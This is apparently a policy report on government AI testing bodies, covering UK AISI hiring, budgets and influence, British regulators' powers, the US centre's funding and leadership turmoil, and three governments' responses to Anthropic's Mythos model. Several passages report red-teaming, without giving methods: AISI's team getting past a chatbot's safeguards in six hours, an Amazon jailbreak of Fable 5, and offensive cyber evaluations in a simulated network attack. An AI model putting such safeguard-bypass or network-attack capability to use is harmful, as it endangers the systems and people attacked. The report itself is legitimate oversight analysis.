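Even with the allowance, only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 (about $195,000), and many staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some called their job a government "tour of duty". The institute has therefore relied on public spirit as well as better pay.

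The institute also had to hire quickly. AI specialists often expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Civil service recruitment normally requires fair and open competition, but the Commission, which regulates it, can by law make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The institute approached the Commission in 2024, and the two then piloted "class approvals". The Commission approves a type of post in advance, and the institute can then fill a small number of those posts without a full competition if it meets set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews.

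Hiring this quickly makes recruitment less open. Good candidates may never hear of a job, and managers may favour people they already know. The Commission tries to limit this risk by monitoring each use and publishing the more senior exceptions, and it raised the department's allowance only after the institute had improved its reporting. It has since extended class approvals to other organisations, so British regulators could probably use them too. But the Commission describes exceptions as a way to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, so they are less suitable for building a permanent staff.

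For technical jobs, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, an American, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. Security vetting narrows the choice, because the common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. The £145,000 job needs such a clearance, so an engineer who had just arrived from San Francisco probably couldn't take it. Non-technical staff must also meet the civil service's ordinary nationality rules, so the institute has a smaller pool of candidates for policy jobs.

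Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, told Transformer that its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it work like "great startups within government". The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind whom other researchers wanted to work with. But hiring from the industry brings conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined.

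A start-up may also be slower to answer to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. This is a small matter for a research body but would be more serious for a regulator that could fine companies.

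Another AI unit in the same government department did much worse at hiring. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds tools for the civil service, had 46 employees in June 2025 instead of the 70 it had promised. It spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, and the department mainly blamed slow recruitment, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. The comparison suggests that money alone would not have been enough for UK AISI. However, it doesn't show how much the institute's hiring methods helped, because the institute could also offer researchers early access to frontier models.

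### Staff, budget and departures

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, up from about 90 in August 2025, when it had about 250 staff in total. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but it probably counted only technical staff.

Press reports of the institute's annual budget are fairly consistent. Mint puts it at £66 million. The Associated Press reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV, that the US centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million. Larger figures cover several years. Mint reports a grant of £240 million in 2025, and The New York Times puts total government backing at £360 million.

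The institute doesn't appear to publish figures on how long its staff stay or where they go next. A few people have moved between the institute and the AI Office. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, now works at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. None of these people went to an AI company, but they are too few to tell us much about a staff of 250.

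The institute also lost a full-time leader in September 2026. Jade Leung had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up the two jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Very few people could do both jobs, and the government had not named a new adviser when it announced the change.

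Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at the frontier company Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

### What the existing regulators can do

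At least 13 British regulators have remits that involve AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026: Ofcom, the communications regulator; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), shows that their positions differ considerably.

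| Regulator | Resources it reported | Powers that bear on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | About 100 technology experts and about 60 AI and machine learning experts | Large fines; can ask a court to restrict access to a service | Covers only certain sectors and types of service; some chatbots and image generators fall outside |
| ICO | No figure; it works within the budget it has | Investigations across the whole economy; new powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports | Covers only personal data |
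| EHRC | £17.1 million a year, the same as in 2012 | Can demand evidence about discriminatory systems | Too few staff and too little money to use its powers fully |

Ofcom seems to have solved much of its hiring problem. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said the pace of change was the biggest challenge but Ofcom had the resources to meet it. Its 60 AI experts outnumber the AI Office's safety team. However, Ofcom oversees an estimated 150,000 online services, and probably few of its experts have tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

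The EHRC is much weaker. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said £17.1 million was the minimum it needed in 2012 to carry out its legal duties, and that the freeze amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. Since then it has taken on new work, such as gender pay gap reporting. Its budget is now about a quarter of UK AISI's, although it covers equality law for all of Great Britain. The government had said it would discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said nobody had done so with the EHRC.

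In one case, the EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the facial recognition system, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. The law already gave him a claim, but he could not have afforded to bring it without that support. The main shortage here was money for casework, and an expert in frontier models would have added little.

William Malcolm, an executive director of the ICO, said that its new powers would let it require a report from an outside expert, at a company's expense, on how the company had built and tested its system. This could help the ICO, which cannot match industry pay, get technical help without employing all of it. Its own staff would still have to judge the report.

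All three regulators deal mainly with how people use AI or personal data, and none of them can refuse approval for a new AI product. Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models", the large general models on which other products run. If the hacking case from the start of this report arose in Britain, UK AISI could probably assess the model's abilities at least as well as the AI Office could. But an ability to break into computer networks is not in itself discrimination, misuse of personal data or illegal content on a platform, so none of the regulators would have an obvious case to bring, however many experts it hired.

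### The call for a single regulator

Several members of the committee wanted a dedicated AI regulator. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, which do great good and great damage and have their own regulator. Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, a general technology whose effects each sector's regulator handles. If the government created a central body, he wanted it to delegate to Ofcom wherever Ofcom had the expertise. Stephenson's priority was to fund the existing regulators properly and help them work together.

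In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, had made a similar request that month for an independent watchdog that could block uses of AI and require audits, as MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports. Others oppose the idea. In a House of Lords debate in June, the Conservative peer Mark Harper argued that existing regulators should apply a set of common principles and weigh them against their duties to support growth and innovation (Hansard, 2026).

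The shortage of experts partly supports the case for a single AI regulator and partly the case against it. If thirteen regulators each try to hire AI specialists, they will bid against one another, and the smaller ones will lose. A single regulator could put those specialists in one place. But it would need staff quickly, and the obvious places to find them are UK AISI and Ofcom, so at first it might mostly move experts from one public body to another. It would also have to relearn much of what the existing regulators know about their own sectors.

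A narrower law covering only frontier models would need far fewer people. The government had promised one. But an earlier witness said, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that its consultation had been delayed and the bill would probably be too narrow to deal with systems already in use.

### How much the institute can influence

UK AISI's findings reach ministers quickly. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his government disbanded the science department and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, worried that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, about the time it takes to develop three generations of frontier models.

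In late November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee their warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although the institute was highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter also described current safety techniques as having "significant limitations".

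Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute will publish proposals for international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Few research bodies have this much influence on a head of government. But Burnham could only offer the companies the institute's help with evaluations and ask them to be open.

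The institute also influences the companies directly. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and its American counterpart with none. Davies told The New York Times that his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and that companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back.

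These credits are good evidence of technical skill and some evidence that the institute's work makes models safer, but weaker evidence that it influences the decisions that matter most. A company has its own reasons to fix a flaw that could embarrass it, especially if the fix is cheap. Delaying a release for months would cost far more, and the credits don't show that the institute has ever persuaded a company to do that. Companies also write these reports themselves and decide what goes in them.

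Access is the institute's weakest point. It has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026), but no law requires companies to honor them. The New York Times reports that companies don't tell the institute's researchers how they train their models. In September 2026, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

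The institute's staff were as skilled during those 17 days as before, so higher pay or faster hiring would not have helped. A legal right of access might have helped, although an American company could still have found it hard to obey British law against its own government's wishes.

### Should the testers also enforce the rules?

One reasonable argument for keeping testing and enforcement apart is that a company has less to fear from a tester that cannot fine it. The company may share an unreleased model, admit that a safeguard is weak and let its engineers talk to the testers without a lawyer present. Once a test can lead to a penalty, the company needs formal rights of reply and has a reason to reveal as little as the law allows. Separation also leaves testers more time for testing. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, while many people at UK AISI can work entirely on advanced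 models, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer.

One objection to relying on the institute is that its findings have no legal force, so the company decides whether to act on them. Farrell praises the speed of the British response to Anthropic's Mythos model but argues that the response lacked enforcement power. He wants the EU to copy Britain's pay and hiring methods while keeping its own legal powers. Cooperation is also least reliable when the stakes are highest, because a company that has spent billions on a model has the most to lose from an honest test just before release.

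British regulators' experience casts some doubt on the idea that enforcement drives companies away, because a regulator can evidently punish some companies and still work closely with others. The ICO can punish companies, but for five years it has also run a "sandbox", where companies develop products with its advice. Malcolm said such early work with developers was among the most effective things the ICO does. Ofcom also has strong powers, and Breeze said the industry's response to regulation had been encouraging. Both men were describing their own organisations' success, and advice about personal data is less sensitive than access to an unreleased frontier model.

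A compromise that kept UK AISI separate but let a regulator use its findings would lose most of the benefit of separation, because companies would soon notice and start to treat the institute's testers as investigators.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using the government's buying power instead. The institute would help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for critical national infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. This would give the institute's standards some commercial weight without turning it into a regulator. The proposal would not help much if the institute found a serious danger in a particular frontier model.

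A law could also give the institute a right to test frontier models but no power to punish their developers. The institute would then depend less on companies' goodwill, and they would still have little to fear from talking to it. It would need a few lawyers to write and defend its requests for access, but it could probably leave most of its technical teams as they are. Another body would still need the power to act when a company ignored a serious finding, and none of the three regulators that gave evidence in February clearly has that power.

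## The US centre for testing AI models: skilled staff, little money and no legal authority

Like UK AISI, its American counterpart tests frontier models but has no power to regulate their developers. Its budget is much smaller than the British institute's, even though most of the leading developers are American. In 2026 it lost two directors in about three months, and White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

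### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). By the end of that month the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

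The centre's staff already faced possible layoffs in February 2025, when their director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that she was leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains the centre, had no permanent director.

The centre is a research unit, and its head reports to the director of NIST. Lutnick made it the AI industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends 17 tasks for the centre, including national security evaluations, voluntary standards and analysis of foreign competitors. The plan is not binding.

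### Voluntary agreements and more than 40 evaluations

The centre can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden administration. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They give the centre this access voluntarily, whereas the AI Office would have to justify it in a formal decision. The centre's testers can also work in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

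By its own count, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that the companies had not released. That is more than one a month since its founding, a respectable rate for a small team, though a quick check of one capability may count the same as a month of attacks on a model's safeguards. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out that the centre has published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro but has revealed little about its methods. Outsiders therefore can't judge most of the 40 evaluations.

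Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept the system voluntary. It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order also states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. If the centre found that a model could break into defended networks, it could warn the developer and other agencies, but it could not delay the release.

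The US centre can test AI models, but it has no power to set binding standards and has stopped publishing its results. In American car safety, by contrast, government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards, as the Associated Press explains in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Staff and the "severe shortage of candidates"

Many people in Washington consider the centre's technical staff among the best in government. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend). Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the centre. If UK AISI still had about 250 people, the centre had fewer than 85.

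In a job notice for the team that assesses frontier models, NIST cites a "severe shortage of candidates", which is the legal ground on which it can use direct-hire authority. Federal managers normally have to rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct hire lets them skip both steps and choose anyone who meets the minimum requirements, although some displaced federal employees still have priority.

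The phrase is weaker evidence of a shortage than it sounds. NIST classes the post as an information technology job, so the shortage is probably of IT workers in general, not specifically of people who can test frontier models. The minimum requirements are also modest. The lower of the two grades requires a year of specialised experience in areas such as machine learning research and software engineering, and a degree cannot replace that year. Neither grade requires legal or regulatory experience. That makes sense because the centre never has to defend a decision in court, but it means the centre is not building expertise that combines AI safety and regulation.

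Other conditions probably keep good candidates away. CAISI employees must be US citizens, so it can't hire Britons, although UK AISI can hire Americans. A new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. That might deter an engineer with a secure job at an AI company.

The notice is undated but uses the name CAISI, so it probably came out before the renaming in September 2026. The centre had no vacancies by 30 September, so it was no longer looking for candidates, even if it had struggled to find them earlier.

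### What $10 million buys

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for updates to federal technology. With half of the loan, the centre's 2026 total was about $15 million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, estimated how much it needs. A limited centre that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. An equipped one that could carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan would cost $84 million. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits, office space and other internal costs bring this to about $350,000. The annual appropriation would therefore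 pay for

$10,000,000 ÷ $350,000 ≈ 28 people

before the centre had bought any computing time. IFP also adds 10% for other overheads, and then 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee then costs about $454,000, and $10 million pays for 22 people. Two or three of them would be managers or support staff, if the centre had the ratio of technical to support staff that IFP found at similar organisations.

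| Annual budget | Staff at $350,000 each | Staff with overheads, contracts and computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation) | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million (2026, with the loan) | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million (House bill) | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million (IFP's limited centre) | 74 | 57 |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped centre) | 240 | 184 |

These are rough figures. The calculation overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, whom NIST can pay more under special rules. The centre can also borrow staff from other agencies without paying for them.

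Twenty-two people is very few for this work. Testers have to draw out what a model can do and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed only because the question was faulty. With six teams, the centre would average fewer than four people per team.

The $84 million estimate comes from an advocate, IFP, but it isn't obviously inflated. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with UK AISI's staffing. About a quarter of the $52 million that IFP assigns to the centre's main activities would pay for recruitment schemes, international standards and work with industry rather than testing, so a budget for testing alone could be smaller.

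The centre is so much smaller than the British institute mainly because it has less money to pay salaries with. Pay levels don't explain the gap, since the $195,200 salary in IFP's model is almost exactly what UK AISI offers at the top of its usual range. The government could easily provide more money. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it. Moving 1% of the account, or $11 million, would have raised the centre's 2026 budget to the level IFP considers the minimum.

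The loan probably affected hiring too. The last fiscal year it covered ended on 30 September 2026, the same day that NIST updated the centre's careers page. NIST gives no reason for the lack of vacancies, but losing a third of the budget could explain it.

### The funding bills

The White House asked Congress for $27 million to fund the centre in 2027, slightly more than the cost of IFP's limited version. It made the request before Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could carry out cyberattacks. Congress was late with that year's spending bills, and senators released one for another department only on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. That month, the Associated Press still gave the centre's budget as $10 million.

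A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would put the centre into law for the first time, so that a future administration could not simply abolish it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the bill, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

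The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know the exact amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's sources instead blamed a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, so party disagreement doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

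*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills the committee approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine several into one bill for a vote in December. At the start of December there was no sign that either chamber had passed H.R. 9363. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will decide which AI bills move first in the new Congress.

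H.R. 9363 would make the centre more secure, but it would not oblige any company to act on the centre's findings. Obernolte's wider draft package would have gone further by letting the centre license outside auditors. A rival bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would create the legal power that the centre lacks but give it to the National Security Agency (NSA). Before a model's release, NSA testing would be mandatory and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations.

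### Two directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lasted only four days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

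The two accounts are compatible because the department never gave a reason. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The Post's explanation fits that dispute, but no official has confirmed it publicly. Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model. If both reports are right, the government rejected a former Anthropic employee who could have helped test a model it was using.

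His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In April, however, a spokesman had presented Fall simply as the next director, and said he had the scientific leadership America needed to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. The Commerce Department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who heads NIST, was running it as well.

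The best preparation for leading the centre is probably experience at a frontier company. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where a test can go wrong and which of a company's answers to doubt. That experience also brings conflicts of interest, which ordinary measures can reduce. NIST requires new staff in these jobs to disclose their financial interests, and a director could sell any shares, as Ian Hogarth did at UK AISI. The director could also leave decisions about a former employer to a deputy, but there are so few frontier developers that this would exclude the director from a large part of the centre's work.

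If the reports are correct, none of these measures would have changed the outcome for Burns, because the objection was to Anthropic's quarrel with the government. The administration evidently doesn't reject everyone from the industry. Christiano came from OpenAI and still held his post in July. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led AI policy in the White House early in Trump's second term, were technology investors with no background in testing models. A candidate's prospects can therefore depend on a former employer's relations with the president, which may change within months.

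This probably affects people who never applied. A senior researcher who leaves an AI company may give up shares worth more than a decade of government pay. Few would do so for a job they could lose within a week for reasons unrelated to their work. The Burns case may therefore have worsened the shortage of candidates, although there is no evidence yet of how many people it put off.

### Closer to the White House

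In June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the new executive order. They had also told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Both instructions appear in a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally.

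The halt in publication continued past the summer, and members of Congress began to ask about it in August. A little of the centre's work still appears through partners. In October the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a test may help agencies assess models, but it doesn't replace the centre's own findings about particular models.

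That same month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA, which carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information. The three officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

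Critics see this as a loss of independence. They fear that the White House could change or suppress findings, including those about cyberattacks or biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, sees a wider push to treat model safety as a matter of national security. He argues that this favours secrecy and sidelines risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

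Others argue that the move could bring the centre influence and perhaps money. It had little of either inside the Commerce Department. When the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June, the centre played only a minor part in the decision. It was also not listed as a participant in Gold Eagle, a White House programme that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities. A White House official told The Information that the centre was moved because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Officials who work alongside the president's advisers may be able to warn them privately before a decision, which can do more good than publishing a report that nobody in power reads.

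Kratsios and Cairncross, the two men who would oversee the officials, have different records on the centre. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to attract talented people for short tours of duty. Cairncross was among the officials who stopped its public reports. In November his office also refused to give a non-profit key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement to settle a lawsuit over them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

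So far there is more evidence that the centre has lost independence than that it has gained influence. The public can no longer read its assessments, and there is no visible sign of extra money. A larger budget request for 2028 would be evidence of greater influence, as would the White House acting on a finding that a favoured company disliked. The next sign may come in early 2027 from the Super Intelligence Force, a group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group has 120 days from its creation in October to recommend what role the federal government should play. Its leaders include the head of the federal personnel office, who could help with slow hiring, but nobody from the centre is on Trump's list.

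### A shortage of experts or a failure to use them?

In 2026 the government's failure to use and keep experts hurt the centre more than a shortage of them did. The centre had found a qualified and willing director, but the government removed him. It had staff who could test frontier models, but officials hid their findings and made major decisions largely without them. It also ended the fiscal year with no vacancies, so more applicants would not have helped immediately.

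Some evidence points the other way. Kratsios told Congress that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, and he is probably right. The centre's reputation for technical skill also comes partly from people who want it to grow. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent model reports do not credit the centre. This may be because its work was weaker, but it may also be because its team was smaller or its findings went only to other agencies.

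The shortage of people would matter much more if Congress provided the money. An $84 million budget would pay for about 184 people, perhaps 160 of them in technical or policy jobs. Only about 600 people worldwide worked on technical AI safety in 2025, by the rough count given earlier, and many of them are not US citizens. The centre could also recruit cybersecurity specialists, biologists and software engineers from outside the field, but it would need experienced testers to train them. It would therefore have to grow over several years and would be unwise to lose any of its senior staff.

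## Claude Mythos: one model and three governments

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and Britain, the United States and the EU all had to respond. Britain's testers got access to the model almost immediately but could do nothing more than publish what they found. American officials took its successor offline with little input from the government's own testers. The EU, which was about to gain legal powers over such models, waited five months for access.

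Mythos is the name of several models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own systems, but did not release it publicly, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms that used the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. The American restrictions in June covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview.

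### Britain: results within six days

UK AISI published its test results for Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

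Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%), but even one success shows that the model can complete the attack. The test network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and made no claim about well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

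The institute's expertise helped, because it had been building cyber tests since 2023 and had a set ready when the model arrived. It may also have had the model before the public announcement, so the testing may have taken longer than six days.

Two days after the results came out, ministers warned businesses that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare skills (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The following week Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, urging them to keep investing in cyber defence.

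The two letters described the institute's finding differently. The ministers called Mythos substantially more capable than earlier models, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*, while Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The institute had found continued improvement on the separate tasks and significant improvement on the long attack, so each letter reflected part of the result. The difference hardly matters in a general warning, since the advice to install updates and control access is the same either way, but in a legal case the company's lawyers would point it out.

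Britain responded quickly, but its response was aimed at possible victims of an attack. It did not affect who could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic alone decided.

### The United States: uneven access

In April, the US National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other critical services, still had no access two weeks after the announcement, Axios reported, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do.

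The reason is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that it had fewer resources than he would like. The government was also divided over Anthropic. The White House was negotiating to use the company's model despite the Pentagon's blacklist, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). IFP calls the federal government "largely unprepared" for Mythos and notes that officials hurriedly set up a task force and called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

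CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, two months after the announcement. Even then, the White House had not set clear rules for using it, a US official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

### The June export controls

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered everyone outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both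 models for everyone.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the two sides' differing accounts of the day. An administration official said the government had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to cooperate and that the administration had acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

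CAISI belongs to the same department but had little to do with the decision. It seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly either briefed officials on the model's capabilities or was briefed on them himself. According to Politico reporting cited by Transformer, seven officials took part in the first White House discussions. They included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

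CAISI could have helped determine whether the jailbreak let an attacker do anything that weaker models could not. Anthropic later ran that comparison itself and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the jailbreak added very little danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month, so the public has no independent comparison.

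The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. A person familiar with the matter said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). An official separately told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences. A test of Fable's safeguards would not have settled either concern, so officials may have had reasons to act that CAISI's evidence could not address.

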